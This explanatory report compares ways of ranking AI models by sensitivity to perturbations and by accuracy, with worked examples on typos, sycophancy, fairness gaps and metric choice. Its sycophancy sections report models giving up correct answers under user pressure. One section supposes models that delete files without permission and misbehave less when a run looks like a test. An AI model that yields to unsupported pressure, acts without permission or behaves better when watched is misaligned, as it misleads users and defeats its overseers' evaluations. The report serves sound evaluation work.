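# Ranking AI models by sensitivity to a perturbation and by accuracy: why the two orderings disagree and how to report both

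## Two ways to rank the same models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with known answers. Evaluators use benchmarks to compare AI models, and the usual score is accuracy. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes accuracy as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items. These items tend to have correct spelling, a tidy layout and a single wording. But people who use language models (AI systems that produce text in response to text) type in a hurry, paste in stray material and phrase the same request in many ways. Evaluators therefore also alter the items on purpose and check how this affects the answers.

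A perturbation is a deliberate change that an evaluator makes to a test input or its setting to see how the model responds. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) includes typos, paraphrases, added phrases, and rows of quotation marks or blank lines around the question. It counts a perturbation as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains the information needed to answer it. An ideal model would give the same right answer with or without such a perturbation.

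An evaluator with results for the original and perturbed versions of a test can rank models by how much their results change between versions or by how often they are right. The two rankings can differ, and in an extreme case the model ranked first in one is last in the other.

### One question, with and without typos

In *perturber*, a description of IBM software that produces perturbations, Tran (2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of multiple-choice science questions. The original question is "What best describes skin?", and the right answer is option B, "flexible". The perturbed question is "Whaft best describeSS skin?", with the same options. A model chose B for the original and C, "brittle", for the version with typos. Few readers would see a difference in meaning, and a separate language model that Tran used as a judge rated the questions equivalent. But a language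 model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a typo can split a common word into fragments that were rare in the model's training text.

One item is too little evidence to judge a model by, so the evaluator runs the whole benchmark twice, first unchanged and then with the perturbation. Baseline accuracy is the share of items the model answers correctly in the first run, and perturbed accuracy is the share in the second. The drop is baseline accuracy minus perturbed accuracy, in percentage points. A model that gets 90 of 100 items right without typos and 80 right with them has a drop of 10 points. If the model scores higher with typos, the drop is negative.

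The size of a drop can be misread because some evaluators divide it by the baseline, so the same fall from 90 to 80 becomes 11%. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which compares 41 models on working out what a user wants, states that its figures are percentage points, not relative changes.

Baseline accuracy and perturbed accuracy are both levels, meaning they measure how well a model performs in a given condition. The drop is baseline accuracy minus perturbed accuracy, so readers can calculate it from the two levels but can't recover the levels from the drop alone. For example, a model that scores 95% in both conditions has the same drop, zero, as a model that scores 25% in both.

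### Four outcomes for each item

The drop is a net figure. To see what lies behind it, an evaluator sorts the items by whether the model was right before the perturbation and whether it was right afterwards. For the model that goes from 90 to 80, the result might look like this:

| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right originally** | 77 | 13 | 90 |
| **Wrong originally** | 3 | 7 | 10 |
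| **Total** | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The top row adds up to the baseline accuracy, 90%, and the left column adds up to the perturbed accuracy, 80%. The typos made 13 correct answers wrong and 3 wrong answers correct, so accuracy dropped by 10 points. The 77 answers that were correct both times and the 7 that were wrong both times don't affect the drop.

Each row gives another rate. The break rate is the share of originally right answers that turn wrong, here 13 out of 90, or 14.4%. The repair rate is the share of originally wrong answers that turn right, here 3 out of 10, or 30%. The two rates have different denominators, so the repair rate can be higher than the break rate even when the model's accuracy falls.

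A typo can repair a wrong answer, sometimes because the model had scored two options almost equally and the small change tipped it to the right one. Repairs offset breaks in the net figure. If typos break 10 answers and repair none, a model goes from 90 correct answers to 80, and the same happens if they break 20 and repair 10. Tran points out that if a study measures only average accuracy, an edit can appear to have no effect when it has changed many answers in both directions.

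The same table serves for other kinds of before-and-after comparison. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, applies it to models that reconsider their own answers, with "HarmRate" for the break rate and "RecoveryRate" for the repair rate, and sets out how the rates combine. In the terms used here:

drop = (baseline accuracy × break rate) − ((1 − baseline accuracy) × repair rate)

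For the model in the table, the drop is 0.90 × 0.144 minus 0.10 × 0.30, or 0.13 minus 0.03, which is again 10 points. The drop also depends on a model's baseline accuracy. Suppose two models both have a break rate of 10% and a repair rate of 10%. If one has a baseline of 90%, typos break 9 answers in every 100 and repair 1, for a drop of 8 points. If the other has a baseline of 50%, typos break 5 and repair 5, for a drop of zero. The drops differ because the more accurate model has more right answers that typos can break and fewer wrong ones that they can repair.

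The table does not show changes from one wrong answer to another. If a model answers "brittle" to the original question and "stiff" to the misspelled one, and both are wrong, the item goes in the bottom right cell along with items on which the model repeated the same mistake. The flip rate includes these changes because it is the share of all items whose answer changes under the perturbation, whether or not either answer is correct. If 2 of the 7 items in that cell moved from one wrong option to another, then 13 + 3 + 2 = 18 answers changed, and the flip rate is 18%.

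Not all papers define "flip rate" this way. *Exact on Paper* (2026), which tests whether changes in the software that runs a model alter its results, reports a "correctness flip rate", the share of items whose grade changes. *Who Flips?* (2026), which challenges models with arguments for wrong answers, counts flips only among answers that were initially right, which is what this report calls the break rate. For the model in the table, the three definitions give 18%, 16% and 14.4%. All three figures are correct, but readers comparing flip rates across papers should first check what each one counts.

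### Two models and two winners

A second invented model takes the same test as the model whose score goes from 90 to 80. The test has 100 questions with four options each, and this model answers "B" to every one. If the right answers are spread equally across A, B, C and D, it scores 25. It still answers "B" every time when the questions contain typos, so it scores 25 again.

A score of 25 is chance level for four options. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gives the general version, in which an evaluator places the right answer in each of the four positions in turn, and a model that chooses only by position averages exactly 25%, however strong its preference. If B happened to be right for 28 questions, the always-"B" model would score 28 with no knowledge of the subject.

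| | Always-"B" model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy | 25% | 90% |
| Perturbed accuracy | 25% | 80% |
| Drop | 0 points | 10 points |
| Break rate | 0% | 14.4% |
| Repair rate | 0% | 30% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 18% |

The always-"B" model ranks first by sensitivity to typos because its accuracy doesn't drop. Its break rate and flip rate are also zero, so these more detailed measures would not reveal its weakness, though some other sensitivity measures take the baseline into account. The stronger model ranks first by accuracy, leading by 65 points on the clean test and by 55 on the misspelled test, where it is still more than three times as accurate as the always-"B" model.

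Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The sensitivity ranking measures how much the input change affects a model's answers, and for the always-"B" model the effect is zero. The accuracy ranking measures how often a model is right. People can easily mistake one for the other because "robust", "stable" and "consistent" all sound like praise. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the definition of robustness in that draft guide to benchmark testing as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". The always-"B" model fully meets that definition for typos, because the definition sets no minimum level of performance.

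No one would deploy a model that always answers "B", but it is a useful limiting case because the rankings disagree completely and the cause is obvious. Published studies find less extreme disagreements among real models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) advise readers to interpret low sensitivity together with baseline accuracy.

### The drop as a treatment effect

Ranking models by their drop follows the logic of experiments, even though a low drop can mean little. In a drug trial, the treatment effect is the outcome with the drug minus the outcome without it. When evaluating an AI model, the perturbation is the treatment, and its effect is the change it causes in an outcome. Doctors cannot observe the same patient both taking and not taking the drug, so they compare groups of patients, but evaluators can give the same model the same item in both forms.

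Typos lower the stronger model's accuracy by 10 points across 100 questions. With typos, the model misses 13 questions it had answered correctly, correctly answers 3 it had missed, and scores the same on the other 84. Attributing all 16 changes to typos assumes that the model would give the same answer if it saw the same input twice. Many models vary from run to run, and for those models some of the changes would have happened without typos.

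An experimenter may reasonably want only this number, not the accuracy level. A score of 80% on misspelled questions isn't enough to tell whether typos do any harm, because the model might have scored either 90% or 80% without them. Subtracting the baseline removes what the two conditions share, including the difficulty of the questions and the model's general ability, and leaves the effect of the typos.

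In some experiments there is no right answer, so models cannot be ranked by accuracy. *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption* (2025) describes one in which researchers take a prompt, write a second version that differs in politeness, and send both to GPT-4 Turbo at the same time. They measure the length of each response in tokens. No length is correct, so the only result of interest is how much politeness changes it.

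*Compared to What?* (2026) covers a similar design, in which the experimenter changes one attribute of a prompt, such as a person's gender, to learn whether it affects the output. The paper warns that models may react to almost any edit, so a change in output after a gender swap is good evidence about gender only if edits that should be harmless change the output less. The same warning applies to typos.

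The treatment effect of typos on the always-"B" model is zero. An experimenter would be right to record that result, but it is not a reason to recommend the model.

### Who needs which ranking

Buyers mostly need to know a model's level of accuracy. A company that wants a model to answer customers' questions needs to know how often it will be right on the text customers type, typos included, and perturbed accuracy is the closest measure of that. The accuracy required depends on the use. The Princeton researchers suggest that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks) with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone. A small drop in accuracy under perturbation is a sign that the model will hold up in untested conditions, but it cannot make up for low accuracy to begin with.

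Developers use both rankings at different moments. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues argue in *State of What Art?* that the purpose of an evaluation should decide the metric. A team building a single application can fix the wording of its instructions, so it can reasonably care most about each model's performance with the wording that suits it best. A laboratory releasing a general-purpose model cannot control how people phrase their requests, so it has more reason to study how results vary across phrasings. Someone choosing one model for a platform with many different tasks needs performance that is both high and stable. Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) likewise expect in *CAT* that the relative weight of accuracy and consistency will vary with the task and context.

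Safety evaluators often look first for a change in a model's answer. They do this when testing for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to give way to what a user seems to believe. In an example from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a model that has already given its judgement is asked to state its final answer. Its verdict is "acceptable" when the request has no added text, but "wrong" when the request opens with a line in which the user is fairly confident that "this was wrong". The added line contains no argument, so an evaluator can count the change as sycophancy without knowing which verdict is correct. But ranking models on this test alone would give full marks to one that calls everything acceptable. Deciding whether to trust a model's verdicts also requires knowing how often they are correct.

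Researchers who study what happens inside a model between input and output have the most reason to use the sensitivity ranking. They look for pairs of inputs that a person would treat as the same but the model treats differently, such as the two versions of the question about skin, because the point where the model starts to process them differently may explain the error. The stronger model provides 18 such pairs in 100 questions, while the always-"B" model provides none.

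## Deciding what the perturbation should and should not change

An evaluator has to decide which answers a perturbation should change before counting the changes. Typos shouldn't change any, except when a wrong answer happens to become correct. Other edits alter the facts in the question or add an argument, so a good model may have to change its answer.

| Effect of the edit on the right answer | Example | What a good model does | What an unchanging model does |
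|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Typo, paraphrase | Repeats its right answer | Scores the same as before |
| Changes | A different number in a maths problem | Gives the new right answer | Gets at least one version wrong |
| Depends on the evidence | A user objects to the first reply | Changes its answer if the objection gives a good reason | Keeps its mistakes as well as its right answers |

Suppose a problem asks how many pencils there are in 4 boxes of 12, and the evaluator changes the 12 to 15. The right answer changes from 48 to 60. A model that answers 48 both times has a flip rate of 0%. That would look like robustness in a typo test, but here it means the model ignored the new number. Test builders can produce such items in bulk, as in GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that rewrites school maths problems with new names and numbers. They have to update the answer key along with the question,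 or they will mark correct answers wrong.

The same edit can belong in different rows of the table, depending on the question. Changing a patient's age from 40 to 70 should not affect a model's answer about ibuprofen's drug class, but it may well affect advice about the patient's heart. So the evaluator has to classify each combination of edit and question.

When a perturbation changes the right answer, a simple safeguard is to give credit only if the model gets both versions of the question right. A model that always answers "B" then scores zero, because "B" can't be right for both. The safeguard doesn't work for typos because they leave the right answer unchanged, so the model still gets credit on the quarter of questions where the answer is "B".

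### Checking that the meaning survived

An edit that is meant to be harmless may damage the question. If a typo makes "greater than" unreadable and a model changes its answer, the evaluator will record a weakness in the model when the fault is in the question.

In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues tested the four perturbations most likely to damage meaning (typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words). They had GPT-5 judge whether a reader could still reach the original answer from the perturbed question. It compared 100 original and perturbed questions for each perturbation on each of six benchmarks, or 2,400 pairs in all, and 99.8% passed. The five failures involved words essential to a question's logic, such as a split "greater than", or a missing "of" or "to" between two quantities. All five came from two benchmarks and two perturbations, which account for at most 400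 pairs, so the failure rate there was at least 1.25%.

Three expert annotators judged a smaller sample of 35 pairs per combination. They agreed with one another 89% of the time and with GPT-5 94% of the time. Since GPT-5 passed almost everything, the 6% of pairs on which the annotators disagreed with it were probably ones that it passed and they rejected, which suggests that its 99.8% pass rate may be too high. The difference matters when drops are only a few points. Spoiled questions could explain at most 0.2 points of a drop if GPT-5 is right, but up to about 6 points if the annotators are. An evaluator can resolve this by removing every item that either GPT-5 or a person rejected, then recalculating the drop.

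The result also depends on what the judge has to decide. Tran asked a different model whether two texts had the same meaning, and it classified 100% of formatting changes as preserving meaning, but only 74% of word-level changes. The two studies used different edits and judges, but Tran's question is also stricter. Adding "I'm really eager to know" to a question changes the message but not the correct answer. A test of accuracy only requires the correct answer to stay the same. The stricter question is better for measuring the tone or length of replies, because an eager user might reasonably get a different reply.

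A judge that approves every edit would make preservation look perfect, so the check needs some cases that should fail. Tran included edits that change the content, and the judge rated 15% of them as having the same meaning, compared with 67% of the edits meant to be harmless. Romanou and colleagues included some deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the sample, to see whether their annotators would mark them down. They needed this check because about 98% of the annotators' ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, and with so little spread it is hard to tell a careful annotator from a generous one. GPT-4o also graded the paraphrases, but it had written them, so the human ratings are better evidence.

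Tran also measured how many characters each edit changed, because an edit that barely alters the text will preserve its meaning but test very little.

### Control changes and target changes

A good test of models also includes some edits that should change the answer. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, gave models descriptions of patients and asked for recommendations on heart disease under British clinical guidelines. They then edited the descriptions with control changes, such as a new name for the patient, which should not affect the recommendation, and target changes, such as a cholesterol level or diabetes status that puts the patient in another risk group, which should alter it.

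Because replies vary from run to run, Rauba and colleagues collected several replies to each version of the prompt and used software to score how similar in meaning any two were. If the edit had an effect, replies to different versions should be less alike than replies to the same version. To see whether the difference could be due to chance, they shuffled the replies between the two groups many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the groups differed at least as much as the real ones, with a small correction. They recorded a change when the p-value fell below a chosen threshold.

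Each model then gets two scores. Its false positive rate is the share of control changes that moved its replies, and its true positive rate is the share of target changes that did. Three invented models, each tested on 50 control changes and 50 target changes, show why both are necessary:

| | False positive rate | True positive rate | Changes across all 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
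| Erratic model | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Discerning model | 4% | 84% | 44% |

The constant model gives every patient the same recommendation in the same words. Shuffling identical replies makes no difference, so the p-value is always 1 and the test never records a change. If the ranking used only control changes, this model would come first, as the always-"B" model did with typos. Including target changes reveals the problem, because the model doesn't react to any of them. The erratic model reacts to nearly everything, so its high true positive rate is not evidence that it responds to cholesterol in particular. Only the discerning model responds differently to the two kinds of change.

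A stricter threshold lowers both the true and false positive rates, so Rauba and colleagues also traced how the two change together as the threshold varies. The area under this curve summarises how well a model separates target changes from control changes. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none. The constant model gets 0.5 when the usual end points are added to the curve. But the model with the largest area is not always the best choice, because the ranking can change with the false positive rate allowed. Among the models Rauba and colleagues compared, Phi-3 had the highest true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and Mistral-7B had the highest at 5%.

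They also asked models a medical question after telling them to act in one of eight roles. Four roles were medical, such as doctor or nurse, and should have made little difference. The others, including comedian and child, should have changed the replies. GPT-4's replies shifted significantly for none of the medical roles and two of the others. Gemma-2-9B's shifted for three medical roles and none of the others. Phi-3-mini's showed no significant shift for any role, so it passed every control change and missed every target change. It may have ignored the roles, or its replies may have varied so much regardless of role that the test could not detect the effect. Eight roles are too few to rank models by.

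Because the method has no answer key, a model that switches from one bad recommendation to another after a target change still earns a true positive. The two rates measure whether a model reacts to the right changes, so the evaluator still has to check separately whether its new answer is correct.

### When a user objects

Many tests of sycophancy use an objection as the perturbation. The model answers a question, the user disagrees, and the evaluator records whether the model changes its answer. Changing a right answer is usually a failure, but changing a wrong one may be what the user needs, and the change rate alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

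Suppose three models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and a user then objects to every answer:

| | Right answers it abandons | Wrong answers it corrects | Change rate | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn model | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 0% | 60% |
| Selective model | 3 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 35% | 89% |
| Pliable model | 30 of 60 | 5 of 40 | 35% | 35% |

The stubborn model ranks first by change rate, and the other two tie. The selective model has by far the highest final accuracy, while the pliable model is much less accurate than it was before the user spoke. The selective and pliable models differ in both break rate (5% versus 50%) and repair rate (80% versus 12.5%).

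*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) recorded whether each changed answer went from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The study challenged ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions, with objections that ranged from plain disagreement to an invented citation. Across all cases, 43.52% of answers went from wrong to right and 14.66% from right to wrong. Fanous and colleagues counted both as sycophancy, for a total of 58.19%. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of the three on that total, at 62.47%, but the least sycophantic when only harmful changes were counted, at 9.25%. About 53% of its answers had changed from wrong to right.

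These percentages are shares of all cases, so, like the drop, they depend on baseline accuracy. For this reason, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) advises benchmark builders to report the two directions separately. One small model in the paper, Qwen2.5-3B, gave up 43.5% of its right answers when a user proposed a wrong one, and accepted 77.8% of the user's corrections to its wrong answers. With those rates, it would change 47% of its answers on a test where it starts with 90% right, and 68% on a harder test where it starts with 30% right. The model would seem much more sycophantic on the harder test, although it responds to users in the same way.

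A model can change a wrong answer to the right one without a good reason, for example because it believed an invented citation. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that evaluators should judge a change by the support the model had at the time, since the model cannot consult the answer key and good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer. A user who wants correct answers may still care more about whether the final answer is right. An evaluator can largely avoid this conflict by choosing objections for which both standards lead to the same judgment.

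Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, did this with four small open models. When a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one without giving any reason. When it was wrong, the model received a note containing relevant evidence. The averages over four sets of questions were:

| | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after evidence |
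|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1% | 53.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 64.1% |

The two columns rank the models in opposite orders, but the differences in the second column are small, and each model was correcting a different set of mistakes. Qwen3-8B had the highest initial accuracy, so the questions it missed may have been harder. Its low yielding rate doesn't show that it responds well to evidence, but these results aren't enough to conclude that it is merely stubborn.

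Among larger models, Shapira and colleagues found a much wider gap. They presented an answer that contradicted the model's own, and attributed it either to the user or to a trustworthy source such as an expert or a textbook. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But Opus 5 adopted the trustworthy source's answer only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. A test with only unsupported objections would have ranked Opus 5 far ahead on robustness without showing that it also rejected most answers from trustworthy sources.

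Developers who train models against sycophancy face the same problem. Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its right answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the share of right answers it abandoned fell by 32.9 points, but the share of mistakes it corrected after seeing evidence also fell, by 53.7 points. Training the model both to keep right answers and to correct mistakes worked better, improving both behaviors on three of the four question sets for Llama-3.1-8B, but on only one of four for Qwen3-8B.

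Some evidence suggests that the trade-off is avoidable. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in longer conversations with a simulated user, and in one condition told them to put accuracy first. Sycophancy fell in every model; for Gemini 3.8 Flash, it fell from 64.4% of conversations to 7.4%. The judge never found a model refusing to update when the user produced valid evidence. But this was probably an easy test of updating. A closer look at GPT-5.6 Luna on the 55 conversations designed to test updating showed that its first answer was often already right, so it had nothing to correct.

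They tested a measure from another benchmark, SYCON Bench, on the same 55 conversations. The measure counts any change of position as a flip, and it recorded flips in 25 of the conversations. In 14 of those 25, their own judge found nothing wrong, because the model had changed its position in response to good evidence.

What a model does before changing its answer can explain why two models with similar change rates differ in quality. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, models answered arithmetic questions and then received a fairly confident opposing opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. It often reworked the calculation in its reply, and when it did so under pressure, it usually ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, and most of its changes came with no visible working.

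Results also depend on the wording of the objection. In the same study, GPT-5 mini was the model most affected when a user stated the opposite opinion on a moral question. It changed its verdict 38 points more often than when the user simply asked again. A user who questioned the answer without offering another raised the rate by only about 5 points. Across ten models, the ranking by sensitivity to stated opinions was almost unrelated to the ranking by sensitivity to questioning alone. Gupta and colleagues found that naming an alternative answer made models 14 to 49 points more likely to end up agreeing with the user. An evaluator who compares two kinds of objection therefore needs to have both name an answer or neither name one.

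Grading errors can make a model appear to have changed its answer when it hasn't. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated the SycEval procedure on 400 questions and had two models grade the same replies. GPT-4o found a change between right and wrong in 93 cases, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in only 40. The researchers then read the 20 of Gemini's 40 cases that their own judge had cleared. Nine were proper corrections, and in the other eleven the model had kept its right answer but phrased it differently from the answer key.

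Objections can come from other models as well as from users. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) showed models the answers of other models. Unanimous wrong answers increased harmful changes much more than unanimous right answers increased helpful ones. Asking models to reason step by step, or to reflect before revising, did not reliably reduce the harmful changes while keeping the helpful ones.

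### Equal treatment can be equally bad

Evaluators also use perturbations to test for unfair treatment, for example by swapping the gender of a person in the prompt. Where the attribute is irrelevant, the gap between the groups should be zero. But the gap, like a drop in accuracy, does not show how well the model performs for each group. Suppose one medical model gives sound advice to 92% of men and 88% of women, while another gives sound advice to 70% of each. Women would be better off with the first model, even though the second has no gap.

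Fairness researchers call it "levelling down" when a system reaches equality by treating the better-off group worse. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) criticises methods that close gaps this way without helping the people they were meant to help. A gap such as 88% for one group and 92% for the other is still worth investigating, since it may reflect a fault that the developer can fix, but the aim should be to raise the lower figure.

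The builders of StereoSet (2020), an early test of social bias in language models, had to deal with a similar problem. Each item offered a stereotyped continuation of a text, an anti-stereotyped one and a meaningless one. The stereotype score was the percentage of items on which the model preferred the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, with 50 as the ideal. A model that chooses at random gets 50, a perfect result. So Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, who created the test, added a language score, the percentage of comparisons in which the model preferred a meaningful continuation to the meaningless one. They combined the two:

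combined score = language score × min(stereotype score, 100 − stereotype score) / 50

An ideal model has a combined score of 100. The random model scores 50 on both language and stereotype, so its combined score is 50. A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 gets 90 × 40 / 50 = 72, which ranks it above the random model despite its bias. A more fluent model with scores of 95 and 80 gets only 38, which ranks it below the random model. The formula therefore sets the trade-off between language ability and bias, and a reader who disagrees with that trade-off needs to see both scores.

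A model's sensitivity score can improve while qualities besides correctness get worse. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell but the models became colder, which a test of sycophancy alone would have missed. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8% on the conversations designed to test how well a model acknowledged the user's feelings and choices.

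### A model that behaves better when tested

Safety evaluators sometimes vary whether a task looks like a test or like ordinary use. A good model would behave well in both settings, so this is a control change. Suppose model P misbehaves, for example by deleting files without permission, in 30% of runs in either setting. Model Q misbehaves in 1% of runs that look like a test and 4% of runs that look like ordinary use.

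| | Looks like a test | Looks like ordinary use | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Model Q | 1% | 4% | 3 points |

P ranks first by sensitivity because its behaviour does not depend on the setting, but it misbehaves much more often than Q in both settings. In 10,000 ordinary runs, P would misbehave 3,000 times and Q 400 times.

Q's effect still matters because it makes the test misleading. An evaluator who saw only the test-like runs would expect Q to cause 100 incidents in those 10,000 runs, a quarter of the real number. If a company accepts no more than 2% misbehaviour, Q would pass the test at 1% and then exceed the limit in use. P would fail the test, and its test result would accurately predict its behaviour in use. An evaluator who has to choose between them should choose Q, and judge whether it is safe enough by its 4% rate in use.

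## Choosing a measure of sensitivity

Suppose an evaluator runs several models with and without a perturbation that should not change any correct answer. The evaluator can measure sensitivity in many ways, and different measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Some measures need only each model's accuracy with and without the perturbation. Others need the result for each item, several versions of each prompt, or a large set of other models for comparison.

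### Four measures from the same two accuracies

Three invented models take a test of 100 four-option questions, once as written and once with typos. Model A, the stronger model from the earlier example, goes from 90% to 80%. Model B goes from 50% to 42%, and model C from 27% to 26%. An evaluator can calculate four measures from these figures:

- drop = baseline accuracy − perturbed accuracy
- relative drop = drop / baseline accuracy
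- odds ratio = odds of a right answer after the perturbation / odds before it
- loss of above-chance accuracy = drop / (baseline accuracy − chance level)

The odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. A's odds fall from 9 (90/10) to 4 (80/20), so its odds ratio is 4/9, or 0.44. A ratio of 1 means no change, and a lower ratio means a larger fall.

| | A | B | C | Most to least sensitive |
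|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% to 80% | 50% to 42% | 27% to 26% | |
| Drop | 10 points | 8 points | 1 point | A, B, C |
| Relative drop | 11.1% | 16% | 3.7% | B, A, C |
| Odds ratio | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.95 | A, B, C |
| Loss of above-chance accuracy | 15.4% | 32% | 50% | C, B, A |

C looks like the steadiest model on three measures and the most fragile on the fourth, which reverses the order given by the drop and the odds ratio. C started only 2 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and it lost one of them. That point is a single question, so the 50% figure is very unreliable. The always-"B" model has no score on the fourth measure because its baseline is at chance, so the formula divides zero by zero. This is an advantage here because it keeps that model from ranking first.

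The drop is the easiest measure to explain, because it gives the number of extra mistakes per 100 questions. It also lets us split the gap between two perturbed models into their gap at baseline and the difference between their drops. A leads B by 40 points at baseline and loses 2 more points than B when typos are added, so its lead with typos is 38 points. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) makes this split when comparing two types of language model under random changes to their internal weights. A gap between the perturbed models does not establish a difference in robustness, because some of it may have existed at baseline.

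The relative drop is the share of right answers lost under perturbation. *PromptRobust* (2023) introduced it as the "performance drop rate", to put results from different attacks and datasets on one scale. The value is negative if a model improves, and papers treat negative values differently. A ranking by signed values puts the model that improves most in first place. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) instead considers only the size of the change, so it counts CodeGen-2B's slight improvement on perturbed programming tasks as weak robustness.

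### Why no scale is neutral

Every measure determines which falls in accuracy count as equally large. For each measure, the table shows where a model starting from 50% or 27% would have to end up to match A's fall from 90% to 80%.

| Measure | Starting from 50% | Starting from 27% |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | 40% | 17% |
| Relative drop | 44.4% | 24% |
| Odds ratio | 30.8% | 14.1% |
| Loss of above-chance accuracy | 46.2% | 26.7% |

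On the first three measures, C would look less sensitive than A even if typos reduced it to guessing, with an expected accuracy of 25%. The fourth measure avoids this problem, but it makes tiny changes look very large when a model scores near chance. The results do not determine which measure is right. A company that pays for each mistake has a reason to use the drop in accuracy, while a researcher who wants to know how much of a model's knowledge survives typos has a reason to subtract chance.

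The ranking also depends on whether we count right answers or errors. A's errors double, from 10 to 20, while B's rise by 16% and C's by 1.4%. So A is the most sensitive model by relative rise in errors, and B by relative drop in right answers. Image researchers often count errors, as in the relative corruption error used with ImageNet-C, a benchmark of corrupted photographs. The odds ratio avoids this problem because counting errors only inverts it, turning A's 4/9 into 9/4. But the odds ratio magnifies changes near 100%. A fall from 99% to 98% has an odds ratio of 0.49, close to A's 0.44 for a fall of 10 points.

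Dividing by the baseline also treats gains and losses unequally. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a score that falls from 0.8 to 0.1, a relative drop of 87.5%. A rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a relative drop of −700%, so one such gain would cancel out eight such losses in an average.

Some researchers nevertheless use the relative drop to correct for differences in accuracy between models. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested object-detection models on degraded images and scored them by the share of accuracy they kept, which is 1 minus the relative drop. They describe this score as independent of absolute performance, which they say allows comparisons across models and datasets, but they also found that it was roughly linearly related to accuracy.

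Dividing by the baseline score removes the units, but it removes the baseline's influence only if drops are proportional to baselines. The more accurate detectors may have coped better with noise, or the ratio may have favoured them, and the ratio alone can't show which. The more accurate detector also didn't always rank higher. On pixelated images, one version of the detector FIBER-B went from 15.5 to 10.9 and kept 70% of its score. MM-GDINO-B went from 52.5 to 35.7 and kept 68%, so it ranked slightly lower despite scoring more than three times as high in both conditions. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (2026), which tests four language models under 32 noise conditions, gives a better rule by telling readers to consider its relative index together with accuracy under noise.

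### Following each item

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without typos reveals little about how many of its answers changed. C's accuracy fell from 27% to 26%. Its flip rate could be 1%, if the only change was one answer going from right to wrong. It could also be 100%, if 27 answers went from right to wrong, 26 from wrong to right, and 47 from one wrong option to another. B's flip rate could be anywhere from 8% to 100%. High accuracy lowers the maximum flip rate, though. A's must be between 10% and 30%, because only 10 of its original answers were wrong and typos can correct no more than those.

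flip rate = number of items whose answer changes / number of items

The formula needs no answer key, so evaluators can use it on unlabeled data. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Sanvito and colleagues, 2025) defines a sensitivity measure for classification tasks that also works without one, by checking how a model's predictions change when the prompt is rephrased. The paper presents this measure as a complement to measures of performance. Without an answer key, evaluators can't tell whether a change made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

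To allow for variation between runs, Zhang and colleagues ask each question repeatedly and compare the probability of a right answer with and without irrelevant text:

instability = average over items of |probability with the added text − probability without it|

Because of the vertical bars, the formula ignores the direction of the change. If one item's probability goes from 0.9 to 0.5 and another's from 0.3 to 0.7, the drop is zero but the instability is 0.4. For a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt, every probability is 0 or 1, and instability is the share of items whose grade changes. Typos turn 13 of A's right answers wrong and 3 of its wrong answers right, so its instability is 16%.

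Zhang and colleagues use ten irrelevant texts and average the probabilities across them before comparing the average with the original. This hides changes that cancel out. Suppose a model gets an item right half the time without added text, every time with five of the texts, and never with the other five. The average is still one half, so the item adds nothing to instability. An evaluator can catch such cases by also calculating the change for each text separately.

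Because instability counts improvements as well as losses, Zhang and colleagues add a measure of harm called worst-tail degradation. They sort the items by how much the model's performance changes and average the drop in performance over the worst 10%. This works best when probabilities vary gradually. For A, the 10 worst items all go from right to wrong, so the result is 100%, and it would still be 100% if typos had made 50 right answers wrong.

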